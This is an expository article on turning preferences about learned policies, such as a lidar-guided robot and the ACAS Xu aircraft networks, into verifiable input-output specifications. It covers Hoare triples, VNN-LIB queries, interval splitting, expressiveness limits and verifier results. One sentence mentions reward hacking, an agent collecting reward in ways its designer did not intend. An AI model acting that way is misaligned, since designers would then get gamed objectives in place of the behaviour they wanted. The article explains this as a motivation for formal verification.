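# Writing preferences about a learned agent's behaviour as input-output specifications: what can and cannot be expressed

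## Policies, preconditions and postconditions

A learned agent acquires its behaviour through training, on data or by trial and error, rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Its users still have preferences about how it should act. For example, a robot should not drive into walls, and an aircraft warning system should not advise a turn towards another plane. An *input-output specification* makes such a preference exact. It consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the agent's action must meet on every input in the set. The form comes from program verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. It is useful for learned agents because a software tool can prove or disprove that the condition holds for all the inputs, including those that were never tested.

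### A robot that steers by distance sensors

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained neural networks to drive a Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled research robot, past obstacles to a target. The robot has no map. It has seven lidar sensors, which measure distance by laser, spaced 30 degrees apart with a range of one metre each. The network's nine inputs are the seven lidar readings and the angle and distance to the target. Two layers of 16 neurons turn these into three scores, one each for FORWARD, LEFT and RIGHT, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. LEFT and RIGHT turn it on the spot.

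The *state* is the full situation of robot and arena at one moment, including the position of every obstacle. The *observation* is what the network receives, here the nine numbers. Many states produce the same observation: an obstacle two metres ahead and an obstacle five metres ahead both lie beyond the range of the front sensor. The *policy* is the function that maps an observation to an *action*. (Much of the literature uses "state" for both things. The difference matters here, because a condition on the network's inputs can mention only what the inputs contain.)

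Each action changes what the sensors read next, so the policy and environment form a *closed loop*. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*.

Training works through a *reward*, a number that the agent receives after each step. Amir and colleagues used

R_t = (d_{t−1} − d_t) · α − β, with α = 3 and β = 0.001,

where d_t is the distance to the target at step t. The robot earns reward for getting closer and pays a small charge for every step, which favours short routes. Reaching the target adds 1 and a collision subtracts 1. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards counting for less.

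### What the reward leaves open

The reward penalises collisions, but only as one term in an average. A crash that happens once in ten thousand runs lowers the expected total by well under a hundredth, so training provides little incentive to remove it. Amir and colleagues kept 780 networks that had reached the target in at least 96% of training runs, then checked each one for observations on which the robot drives into an obstacle although it could have turned away. They found such observations for 752 networks. A single one is enough to fail a network, so the count doesn't measure how often a robot would crash. But the researchers argue that a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles, and they confirmed on the physical robot that policies that failed the check behaved badly.

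The phrase "behavioral preference", for what a designer wants beyond the reward, comes from *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a training method that restarts the agent near its past violations. Marzari, Liu and colleagues encode the preference as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. They write that reward functions often lead to unforeseen behaviour and make it hard to enforce a particular one. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) criticise both reward functions and demonstrations, the other usual way of conveying what a robot should do, because neither comes with a guarantee. An agent can collect reward in ways its designer did not intend (reward hacking) or copy demonstrations too narrowly, and tasks with many parts or long time spans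 are hard to define with either method.

The reward is still needed. A robot that turned on the spot forever would satisfy every condition of the form "do not drive forward here". Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli therefore propose using such conditions alongside the reward to judge a trained policy, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

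### The Hoare triple

The idea of attaching checkable conditions to a program is almost as old as the computer. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace it to a talk of 1949 in which Alan Turing proposed that programmers make definite assertions about a routine, each of which someone could check separately. Robert Floyd turned this into a formal method for flowcharts in 1967. Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, carried the method over to program text, and his notation became the standard one. In its modern form it reads

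{P} C {Q}

and means: if P is true before the program C starts, then Q is true when C finishes. P is the *precondition*, Q the *postcondition*, and the whole is a *Hoare triple*.

Hoare's own example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. All numbers are whole and non-negative. The precondition is simply "true", which puts no demand on the input, and the postcondition is

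x = r + y · q and r < y.

For x = 7 and y = 2, the program stops with q = 3 and r = 1, and 7 = 1 + 2 · 3. The postcondition has to mention the inputs x and y as well as the results, because "r is the remainder" makes no sense without them.

When y = 0, the loop subtracts zero each time and never ends, yet the triple is valid because Hoare explicitly included the proviso "provided that the program successfully terminates". A triple read this way claims *partial correctness*. *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1974) gives rules for proving *total correctness*, the stronger claim that the program also terminates.

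With P and Q read as sets, the triple is valid when every result that C can produce from a start in P lies inside Q. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023), which compares several program logics, writes this as [C]P ⊆ Q. Equivalently, the triple is valid when P lies inside the largest set of starting points from which C never ends outside Q.

### One run of the policy in place of the program

To get from programs to policies, let C be a single run of the policy f on an input x. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) writes the triple as {precondition} r ← f(x) {postcondition}. Spelled out, the policy satisfies the pair (P, Q) when

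for every x: if P(x), then Q(x, f(x)).

Partial and total correctness are equivalent for a network like the robot's, because each run performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons and therefore always ends.

For the robot, write l₁ to l₇ for the sensor readings from left to right and d for the distance to the target. The wish "do not drive into something straight ahead when you could turn" becomes:

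- P(x): l₄ ≤ a, the other six readings are at least b, and d ≥ c.
- Q(x, f(x)): f(x) is not FORWARD.

The bound a marks an obstacle so near that one step forward would hit it, b guarantees room to turn, and c ensures that the robot has not yet arrived. Since the network outputs scores, Q requires the larger of the scores for LEFT and RIGHT to exceed the score for FORWARD. Corsi and colleagues give a numerical version for a simplified agent that can turn only left or right. They suppose that 0.07 metres is the smallest distance at which the agent, at top speed, can still avoid an obstacle by turning the other way. The precondition restricts the reading on the right to between 0 and 0.07 and all other readings to above 0.07, and the postcondition requires the score for "right" to be lower than the score for "left".

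An input that meets P and whose action breaks Q is a *counterexample*, and a single one refutes the claim. Narrowing P or loosening Q therefore never makes the specification harder to satisfy. If no input meets P, every policy passes.

Many papers on neural networks use a simpler formula. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu et al., 2019), a survey, states the problem as x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, where X is a set of inputs and Y is a fixed set of outputs. Y therefore cannot depend on x, but this limits little for an agent with only a few actions. For example, "Turn towards the side with more room" refers to the input, but a designer can split it into two pairs of sets. One pairs inputs with more room on the left with the action LEFT, and the other pairs inputs with more room on the right with the action RIGHT.

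### Action, next state, outcome

A preference about the robot can concern its action ("Do not choose FORWARD when an obstacle is close ahead"), the next state ("Do not touch an obstacle after this step") or the outcome of the whole run ("reach the target"). The function f returns only an action, so a tool that has only f can check only preferences about the action. Checking the next state also requires a model of the environment, which specifies what each action does in each state. Checking the outcome of the run requires applying that model repeatedly and feeding each resulting state back into the policy.

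The difference between a condition on the action and a condition on the next state is easy to miss, because people often word the first as if it were the second. Amir and colleagues state their safety property as the robot not colliding at the next step. They could check it on the network alone because they had worked out the physics beforehand. The robot turns on the spot, which cannot cause a crash, so only FORWARD is dangerous. The robot's body is also wide enough that a forward step can hit a close obstacle 30 degrees to one side. They built these facts into the bounds of the precondition. If someone measures the robot wrongly and sets the bound *a* too low, the robot will hit things even though the proof succeeds.

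Amir and colleagues had no such shortcut for "reach the target". They found this hard to formulate without a map, so they settled for ruling out certain endless loops, and even that requires several consecutive runs of the network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses the same distinction to divide the whole field into step-wise methods, which leave the environment out, and multi-step methods, which need its dynamics.

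### What a verifier does

A neural network verifier takes a network f, a precondition P and a postcondition Q, and looks for an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(x, f(x)) is false. It either produces such a counterexample or proves that none exists.

A toy network from Amir and colleagues is small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs and computes

N(x₁, x₂) = 2 · max(0, 2x₁ + 5x₂ + 1) − max(0, −4x₁ + x₂ − 2).

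Suppose the output must stay below 7 for all inputs. The input (0, 2) is a counterexample because its output is 2 · 11 − 0 = 22.

Proofs take more work. Let the precondition fix x₁ at −1 and let x₂ range from 0 to 1, and let the postcondition be that the output is below 6. One common method pushes the whole interval through the network. The first max-term is max(0, 5x₂ − 1), which lies between 0 and 4, and the second is x₂ + 2, which lies between 2 and 3. The output therefore lies between 2 · 0 − 3 = −3 and 2 · 4 − 2 = 6. An upper bound of 6 is just too high to prove the claim, although the claim is true because the actual maximum is 5. The bound is loose because it combines the first term at x₂ = 1 with the second term at x₂ = 0, and x₂ can't have both values at once. Splitting the range in half tightens the upper bound to 1 for x₂ up to 0.5 and to 5.5 for x₂ from 0.5 upwards. Both are below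 6, which proves the claim.

Real verifiers refine this splitting in many ways, but the problem is NP-hard, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini note, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network. Some tools therefore leave hard cases undecided, so Liu and colleagues allow three answers: *holds*, *violated* and *unknown*. They call a verifier *sound* if the property holds whenever the tool reports that it does, and *complete* if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a false violation. Even if a method is sound, its implementation may not be. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a set of problems for testing whether verifiers report that a property holds when a counterexample exists.

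Ordinary search for bad inputs takes much less computation than verification, but it can miss many of them. When Amir and colleagues searched for collisions by following the network's gradient towards bad behaviour, they found 1,421 violations, compared with 2,126 using the verifier. A search of this kind also can't prove that a policy is safe, even if it finds no violations.

### Conflicting notation

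The same letters can have opposite meanings in different papers. Many verifiers build on solvers that decide whether a formula is satisfiable ("SAT"). Such a solver is naturally used to check whether some input meets P and produces *unwanted* behaviour. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) and the Turtlebot paper a year later therefore let Q stand for the negation of the desired behaviour, so "SAT" means that the solver has found a counterexample. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli instead use "SAT" for a property that the network respects.

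| Source | The second condition describes | A violation appears as |
|---|---|---|
| Hoare | the wanted result (he calls it R; Q is the program) | no solver involved |
| Liu and colleagues | the wanted output | "violated" |
| Amir and colleagues, Turtlebot | usually the unwanted output | SAT |
| Corsi and colleagues | the wanted output | UNSAT |
| Marzari and colleagues, ε-retrain | the wanted output | some reachable outputs outside Y |
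| Marzari and colleagues, survey | unwanted in the definitions, wanted in the first example | "violate" |

The last row shows an inconsistency within one paper. Its definitions make Y the set of unsafe outputs, but its worked example, a robot with an obstacle ahead, sets Y to "LEFT or RIGHT scores higher than FORWARD", which is the safe behaviour. Applying the definitions to that example would therefore classify the safe behaviour as unsafe, and vice versa.

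From here on, Q states the desired behaviour. A specification contains one or more pairs (P, Q), and a policy satisfies it when every input in each P yields an action in the matching Q. The words "holds" and "violated" replace SAT and UNSAT, whatever terms the original paper used.

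## What an input-output specification can say about one decision

In principle, P and Q can be any conditions, but a verifier accepts a much narrower range because it has to calculate with them. Most tools take a precondition P made of linear inequalities on the inputs and a postcondition Q made of linear inequalities on the outputs. These are enough to limit an output, forbid or require an action, and rank actions against each other.

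### Boxes and polytopes

The simplest precondition gives each input a lower and an upper bound. The combinations of input values within all the bounds form a *box*, which is a rectangle if the policy has two inputs and its higher-dimensional equivalent if it has more. For example, "the front sensor reads at most 0.2 metres and both side sensors read at least 0.5" describes a box.

A box bounds each input separately, so it can't express a condition that compares two inputs, such as "There is at least 0.2 metres more room on the left than on the right". A *polytope*, which is the set of inputs x that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, can express this. The inequalities are written Cx ≤ d, where each row of the matrix C and the matching entry of d make up one inequality. For the readings (x_left, x_right), the condition becomes x_right − x_left ≤ −0.2, so the row of C is (−1, 1) and the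 entry of d is −0.2. Every box is also a polytope, with two inequalities per input.

### Writing down a choice of action

For a policy that outputs a number, such as a speed v, the postcondition can simply be a bound: v ≤ 0.5. For a policy that scores its actions, as the Turtlebot's does, a condition on the action becomes a comparison of scores. (Some networks take the lowest score, which reverses the comparisons.)

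The verifier looks for a violation, so the designer also has to work out what a violation looks like. A *query* is one search for an input that meets a list of constraints all at once. With F, L and R for the scores of FORWARD, LEFT and RIGHT, the common preferences look like this:

| Preference | Postcondition | Violation | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 0.5 | v ≤ 0.5 | v > 0.5 | 1 |
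| Never FORWARD | L > F or R > F | F ≥ L and F ≥ R | 1 |
| Always LEFT | L > F and L > R | F ≥ L, or R ≥ L | 2 |
| LEFT ranks above RIGHT | L > R | R ≥ L | 1 |
| LEFT above FORWARD above RIGHT | L > F and F > R | F ≥ L, or R ≥ F | 2 |

A tie counts as a violation because the inequalities are strict. This is the cautious choice, since the action taken in a tie depends on the tie-breaking rule in the code.

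If the designer allows several actions, the policy fails when some action outside the allowed set scores at least as high as every action inside it. Checking this takes one query for each action outside the set. With ten possible actions, forbidding one therefore takes one query, while requiring one takes nine.

A ranking is often stronger than the designer needs. A designer who wants to stop a robot from turning right might require LEFT to rank above RIGHT. If FORWARD scores 5, RIGHT 3 and LEFT 2, the robot breaks this rule even though it drives forward. Corsi and colleagues write their safety properties as rankings of this kind. With only two actions, a ranking and a ban are equivalent, but with three or more, a policy can fail the ranking without ever taking the banned action.

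The table also shows how an "or" produces several queries. An "or" in the violation gives one query for each alternative, and the specification holds only if every query comes back empty. An "or" in the precondition splits the same way, for example into one query for "obstacle ahead" and another for "obstacle on the left". The total is the product of the two counts, so four boxes and two forbidden actions make eight queries.

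A postcondition that contains "or" can't be split into a separate query for each alternative. Suppose the designer accepts either LEFT or RIGHT, and a good policy turns left on some inputs and right on others. "Always LEFT" and "always RIGHT" are both false for this policy. A single query has to cover both alternatives by looking for inputs where FORWARD scores at least as high as both LEFT and RIGHT.

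### The obstacle example as a VNN-LIB query

Most verifiers read queries in a common file format called VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the current version, with a formal grammar and an exact mathematical meaning for every expression. The network is stored in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format, and the query declares only the shape of the network's inputs and outputs.

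The obstacle example from Corsi and colleagues fits this format well. Their simplified agent has four inputs, the distances to the nearest obstacle in four directions, scaled so that 1 stands for one metre or more. Input x₀ is the distance on the right and x₁ the distance on the left. The outputs are y₀, the score for turning right, and y₁, the score for turning left. As before, y₁ must exceed y₀ whenever x₀ is at most 0.07 and the other distances are above that. Without the opening line that gives the version, the query reads:

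```
(declare-network policy
  (declare-input  X real [4])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))    (assert (<= X[0] 0.07))
(assert (>  X[1] 0.07))   (assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (>  X[2] 0.07))   (assert (<= X[2] 1.0))
(assert (>  X[3] 0.07))   (assert (<= X[3] 1.0))

(assert (>= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

The last line is the opposite of what the designer wants because a VNN-LIB file has to describe a counterexample. The verifier checks whether some input makes all the assertions true together, and if none does, the specification holds. The grammar contains comparisons, "and" and "or", but no "not" or "if … then", so the designer has to negate the postcondition by hand. A designer who forgets and writes y₀ < y₁ will get back an input on which the policy behaves well, labelled as a violation.

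The box takes up 0.07 × 0.93³, or about 5.6%, of all possible inputs, and the proof doesn't cover the rest. For example, an agent with obstacles at 0.05 on the right and 0.06 ahead falls outside the precondition, because one of the "other" distances is too small. Collisions are most likely in tight spots like this, which the designer has to cover with further pairs (P, Q).

Version 1.0 of the format had no formal grammar, and different tools accepted different variants of it. It also made it awkward to write a postcondition that refers to the input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on the annual contest between verifiers, includes a benchmark with this problem. Verifiers must check whether the output of a controller for taxiing aircraft stays within a margin of a linear formula in the controller's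 inputs. The benchmark's designers had to add a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer so that the query could refer to them there. Version 2.0 allows inputs and outputs in the same comparison.

The word "real" in the query means that the verifier treats all numbers as exact. A deployed network rounds after every operation, so two scores that differ slightly in exact arithmetic can come out in the opposite order on the robot. Many verifiers ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues chose to still count these tools as compliant, but they require the designer to permit exact arithmetic explicitly and accept that the proof may fail for the rounded network. A designer who instead writes a type such as float32 asks for a result about the network as it runs.

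Rounding has also led to contradictory results in the competition. Ladner and colleagues explain that in earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to meet the input constraints exactly. One that meets the output constraints only to within 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer overrules another tool's proof.

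### Comparing two scores by intervals

Suppose the two scores in the obstacle example depend only on the right-hand distance x, with y₀ = x for "right" and y₁ = x + 0.05 for "left". "Left" then wins by 0.05 for every x in [0, 0.07].

A verifier based on intervals calculates a range for each score and applies a simple rule: one score is certainly lower than another if the top of its range lies below the bottom of the other's range. On the whole interval, y₀ ranges from 0 to 0.07 and y₁ from 0.05 to 0.12. The ranges overlap between 0.05 and 0.07, so nothing follows. Splitting the interval at 0.035 settles the matter:

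| Values of x | Range of y₀ | Range of y₁ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.07 | 0 to 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.12 | none |
| 0 to 0.035 | 0 to 0.035 | 0.05 to 0.085 | y₀ < y₁ |
| 0.035 to 0.07 | 0.035 to 0.07 | 0.085 to 0.12 | y₀ < y₁ |

The first attempt fails even though both ranges are exact, because they don't show which x produced which score. The score y₀ reaches 0.07 only at x = 0.07, where y₁ is 0.12. Corsi and colleagues point out that verifiers calculating only the range of each output therefore can't always determine which action the policy will choose, even when the ranges are exact.

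The smaller the right action's lead, the more pieces the proof needs. With a lead of 0.05, any piece narrower than 0.05 is small enough. If the lead is only 0.001, the interval needs 71 pieces, and splitting each of four inputs into 71 would produce more than 25 million. A verifier can often avoid this by carrying formulas through the network instead of ranges. In the first case, it computes y₁ − y₀ = (x + 0.05) − x = 0.05 and doesn't need to split the interval.

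If the property is false, splitting has a different problem. If y₀ were 2x instead, "left" would lead only up to x = 0.05. Splitting would prove the property on pieces below 0.05 and refute it on pieces above, but the piece containing 0.05 would stay undecided however small it got. This doesn't matter for a yes-or-no answer, because a single run at x = 0.07 gives y₀ = 0.14 and y₁ = 0.12, a counterexample. It matters for ProVe, the tool that Corsi and colleagues built, which maps the whole violating region to measure its size (the violation rate). ProVe stops splitting below a minimum width, which they set to the precision of the lidar for their robot.

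The pieces don't depend on each other, so ProVe checks many of them at once on a graphics card. On 15 standard properties of aircraft networks, ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total, compared with 25,527 for an earlier tool, Neurify, although ProVe was slower on four of the easier properties.

### Regions with curved edges

Some preferences apply to regions with curved boundaries, which a box or polytope can't describe exactly. Suppose a policy receives the position (u, v) of an obstacle relative to the robot, in metres, and the designer wants to forbid FORWARD whenever the obstacle is less than a metre away. The precondition is a disc, u² + v² < 1. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this because it allows multiplication of variables, but tools don't have to support such queries. If a tool accepts only boxes, the designer has to cover the disc with boxes and run the query on each one.

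A square around the disc has 27% more area than the disc. Twenty upright strips, each 0.1 metres wide and just tall enough to cover the disc, reduce the excess to 5%. With a tool that accepts polytopes, one octagon gives about the same excess.

The square covers more than the designer intended, including obstacle positions such as (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 metres away. A policy that drives forward with an obstacle there fails the check, even though the designer doesn't object to that behaviour. Retraining the policy until it passes may make the robot stop using gaps that it could safely drive through.

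A cover that is too small is more dangerous. Strips that stay entirely inside the disc miss about 7.5% of it. The policy may drive forward at obstacles in the missing part, which are less than a metre away, and the proof will still succeed. For a safety property, the designer should therefore cover too much, check each counterexample, and cut the boxes more finely wherever a counterexample lies outside the disc.

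The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs needed 20 strips, but slicing a five-dimensional ball the same way takes up to 20⁴ = 160,000 boxes. A better choice of inputs can avoid the problem. If the policy received the obstacle's distance and direction instead of its coordinates, the disc would be a box with a single bound, distance < 1.

If a quantity is hard to express in the specification, a designer can also add a few operations to the network that compute it as an extra output. A VNN-COMP benchmark on electricity grids does this for conditions involving sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB can't express. The query stays linear, but the verifier has to handle the sines and cosines inside the network.

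### The exact limit of the form

Even if P and Q can be any conditions, not only ones with flat sides or linear formulas, some preferences still can't be expressed as input-output specifications. The derivation below shows exactly which ones. It is elementary and uses only the definitions, not a published theorem.

Consider policies that are deterministic and memoryless, so that each policy is a function f from inputs to actions. A preference divides these functions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Let S be the set of acceptable policies. A specification with any number of pairs (P, Q) assigns each input x a set of allowed actions:

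Allowed(x) = all actions a such that Q(x, a) is true for every pair (P, Q) with P(x) true.

A policy f satisfies the specification when f(x) is in Allowed(x) for every x. This test does not compare f(x) with f's output on any other input.

Now call a policy g *assembled* from S if, for every input x, some policy f in S has f(x) = g(x). Different inputs may use different members of S. The limit is then:

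**An input-output specification captures a preference exactly if and only if every policy assembled from acceptable policies is itself acceptable.**

*Specification implies assembly.* Suppose a specification captures S, and g is assembled from S. At each x, g takes the same action as some f in S. That action is in Allowed(x), because f satisfies the specification. So g also satisfies the specification and therefore belongs to S.

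*Assembly implies specification.* If every policy assembled from S is in S, then a specification with one pair (P, Q) describes S exactly. P is true of every input, and Q(x, a) is true when some f in S has f(x) = a. Every policy in S satisfies this specification. Conversely, a policy g that satisfies it takes, at each x, an action that some member of S takes there, so g is assembled from S and therefore belongs to S.

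If the set of inputs is finite, it is enough to combine two policies at a time. Suppose that whenever f and h are acceptable, so is any policy that follows f on some of the inputs and h on the others. Given acceptable policies f₁, …, fₙ and inputs x₁, …, xₙ, we can build the policy g that takes fᵢ's action at each xᵢ. We start with f₁, replace its action at x₂ with f₂'s, then its action at x₃ with f₃'s, and so on. Each step combines two acceptable policies and so gives another acceptable policy, which after n − 1 steps is g.

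This shortcut can fail when the set of inputs is infinite, as it does for the preference "brake on only finitely many inputs". Combining two policies that satisfy this preference gives another that does, but combining infinitely many policies that each brake on a single input can produce one that brakes on every input, which violates it.

The test is easy to apply. "Never drive forward when an obstacle is close" passes, since a policy assembled from ones that never do this never does it either. "Keep to one side of the corridor, either side" does not pass. Let the policy choose a side, LEFT or RIGHT, at each of two points along the corridor:

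| Policy | First point | Second point | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | LEFT | LEFT | yes |
| h | RIGHT | RIGHT | yes |
| f at the first point, h at the second | LEFT | RIGHT | no |

A specification that accepts both f and h must allow both sides at both points, so it also accepts the robot that crosses over in the middle. Therefore, no input-output specification captures the preference exactly. The strictest one that accepts every acceptable policy allows everything, so it is useless as a check.

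The designer can get round this in two ways. One is to pick a side, as traffic laws do, and require LEFT everywhere. This specification is easy to check but rejects acceptable policies that always keep right. The other is to write two specifications, "always LEFT" and "always RIGHT", check them separately, and accept a policy that satisfies either one. This gives the right answer for every policy because each specification covers all inputs, whereas a single postcondition of "LEFT or RIGHT" is applied to each input separately and would also accept a policy that switches sides between inputs. If many patterns of behaviour are acceptable, the list of specifications becomes too long, and a relational property, which compares the policy's decisions with each other, is more practical.

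The result holds when any function can be a policy, but restricting the policies can change the answer. Suppose the network outputs a sideways position as one continuous number, from −1 at the left wall to 1 at the right wall, and the postcondition bans values between −0.5 and 0.5. On a box of inputs, a continuous output can't jump over the banned middle, so any such network that satisfies the specification keeps to one side throughout. A pointwise specification therefore captures "either side" in this case. It doesn't when LEFT and RIGHT are separate actions, because the chosen action can flip as soon as one score overtakes the other.

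### What a check costs

Even when a preference fits the form, checking whether a network satisfies it may take too long. This check is NP-hard for networks with the usual max(0, ·) neurons, because such a network can encode a Boolean satisfiability problem. Marzari and colleagues credit the NP-hardness result to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues.

In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, the question is whether some choice of true and false makes a formula true, where the formula joins clauses such as "a or b or not c" with "and". Nobody knows a method that solves all these puzzles efficiently. One VNN-COMP benchmark turns 3-SAT formulas into networks with a single hidden layer, using one neuron per clause and two per variable. A construction of that size works as follows:

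1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
2. For the clause "a or b or not c", a neuron computes max(0, c − a − b). For true-or-false values this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
3. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
4. For each variable x, two neurons compute x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The output y₂ adds these up, so it is 0 only if no input is fractional.

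An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Confirming a counterexample takes one run of the network, but finding one or proving that none exists is hard.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier. The 2026 results of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition, give an idea of the range:

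| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Precondition | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | the whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | regions of the input space | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | tiny changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
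| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

The time limit was about two minutes for each aircraft query and 100 seconds for each query on the transformers and CIFAR-100 classifiers. The aircraft queries originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The robot's network from Amir and colleagues has two layers of 16 neurons and fewer than 500 parameters, so it is small even compared with those in the first row.

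The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, but their operations are harder to bound, and the benchmark's designers had removed the queries that a simple method could verify. The size of the precondition also matters. In the transformer benchmark, each colour value may move by 1/255 in either direction, so it varies over less than 1% of its range. In the obstacle example, three of the four inputs vary over 93% of their ranges. A verifier that succeeds on an image network with millions of parameters may therefore be unable to prove a broad behavioural preference about a policy of the same size.

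The answers aren't always right, either. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample on the main set of benchmarks. One unfinished tool accounted for 955 of these cases, which its developer traced partly to a bug in writing out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one.

A wrong "holds" is much harder to detect than a wrong "violated", because a "violated" answer comes with a counterexample that anyone can run through the network. The organisers rarely know the correct answer in advance, so they credit a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove, and received full marks. That may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out most of the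 queries with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. A longer-term goal for Ladner and colleagues is to require tools to output a proof with each "holds" that a separate program could check.

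## Aircraft collision avoidance: properties checked and collisions found

One of the most popular test cases for neural network verifiers is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of the prototype's networks, each about a single decision, and proved most of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that aircraft following the networks' advice can collide even under ideal conditions.

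### A table compressed into 45 networks

Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which follows hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table of costs instead, as *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains. The designers assign a large cost to a collision and smaller costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer works backwards from possible collisions to find the expected cost of each advisory in each state. In flight, the system looks up these costs and gives the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

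ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft. The aircraft that carries it is the *ownship*, and the other aircraft is the *intruder*. Its horizontal advice depends on seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder, in feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
| v_own, v_int | speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second |
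| τ | seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation |
| a_prev | previous advisory |

Angles increase counter-clockwise from −π to π, so a positive θ places the intruder on the left. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" (COC), which means the ownship need not turn; weak left and weak right, which mean a turn of 1.5 degrees per second; and strong left and strong right, which mean a turn of 3 degrees per second.

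The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce its scores in less than 3 megabytes. They used 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds). Each network receives the other five inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and outputs one score per advisory. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) reports that the developers chose many small networks because of hardware limits, and that this choice also made verification easier.

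It also changes how a designer writes a precondition. To set a condition on τ or the previous advisory, the designer selects the matching networks instead of writing an inequality. Because the previous advisory is an input, a preference such as "continue the turn or end it, but don't start a different one" is a pointwise property, even though it mentions the past.

### The ten properties and their results

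Katz and colleagues wanted to show that the networks give no unnecessary turn advisories, give consistent advice within each region, and don't advise strong turns when τ is large. The table summarises the ten properties and gives the number of networks with each result.

| No. | Situation | Requirement | Holds | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, much slower intruder | COC scores at most 1500 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
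| 2 | same, after a turn advisory | COC does not score highest | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | intruder straight ahead and approaching | not COC | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | not COC | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | strong right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | intruder far away | COC | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | large vertical separation | no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
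| 8 | large vertical separation, after weak left | COC or weak left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | intruder nearby, after weak right | strong left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | intruder far away, after strong left | COC | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of 171 checks, 130 succeeded, 36 found a counterexample and 5 ran out of time. Property 7, the only one for which no check produced an answer, has the broadest precondition, covering every distance, angle and speed the networks were built for.

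The tool, also called Reluplex, extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities. Each of a network's 300 neurons either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the case for every neuron is fixed, the network is linear and properties are easy to check, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex therefore first lets a candidate solution violate the neurons' rules, then repairs the violations, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after repeated repairs. Katz and colleagues report at most 69 nested splits, far below 300. Even so, the checks that finished took about ten days of computing in total, including 50 hours for property 6. The tool also rounds its calculations, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee soundness.

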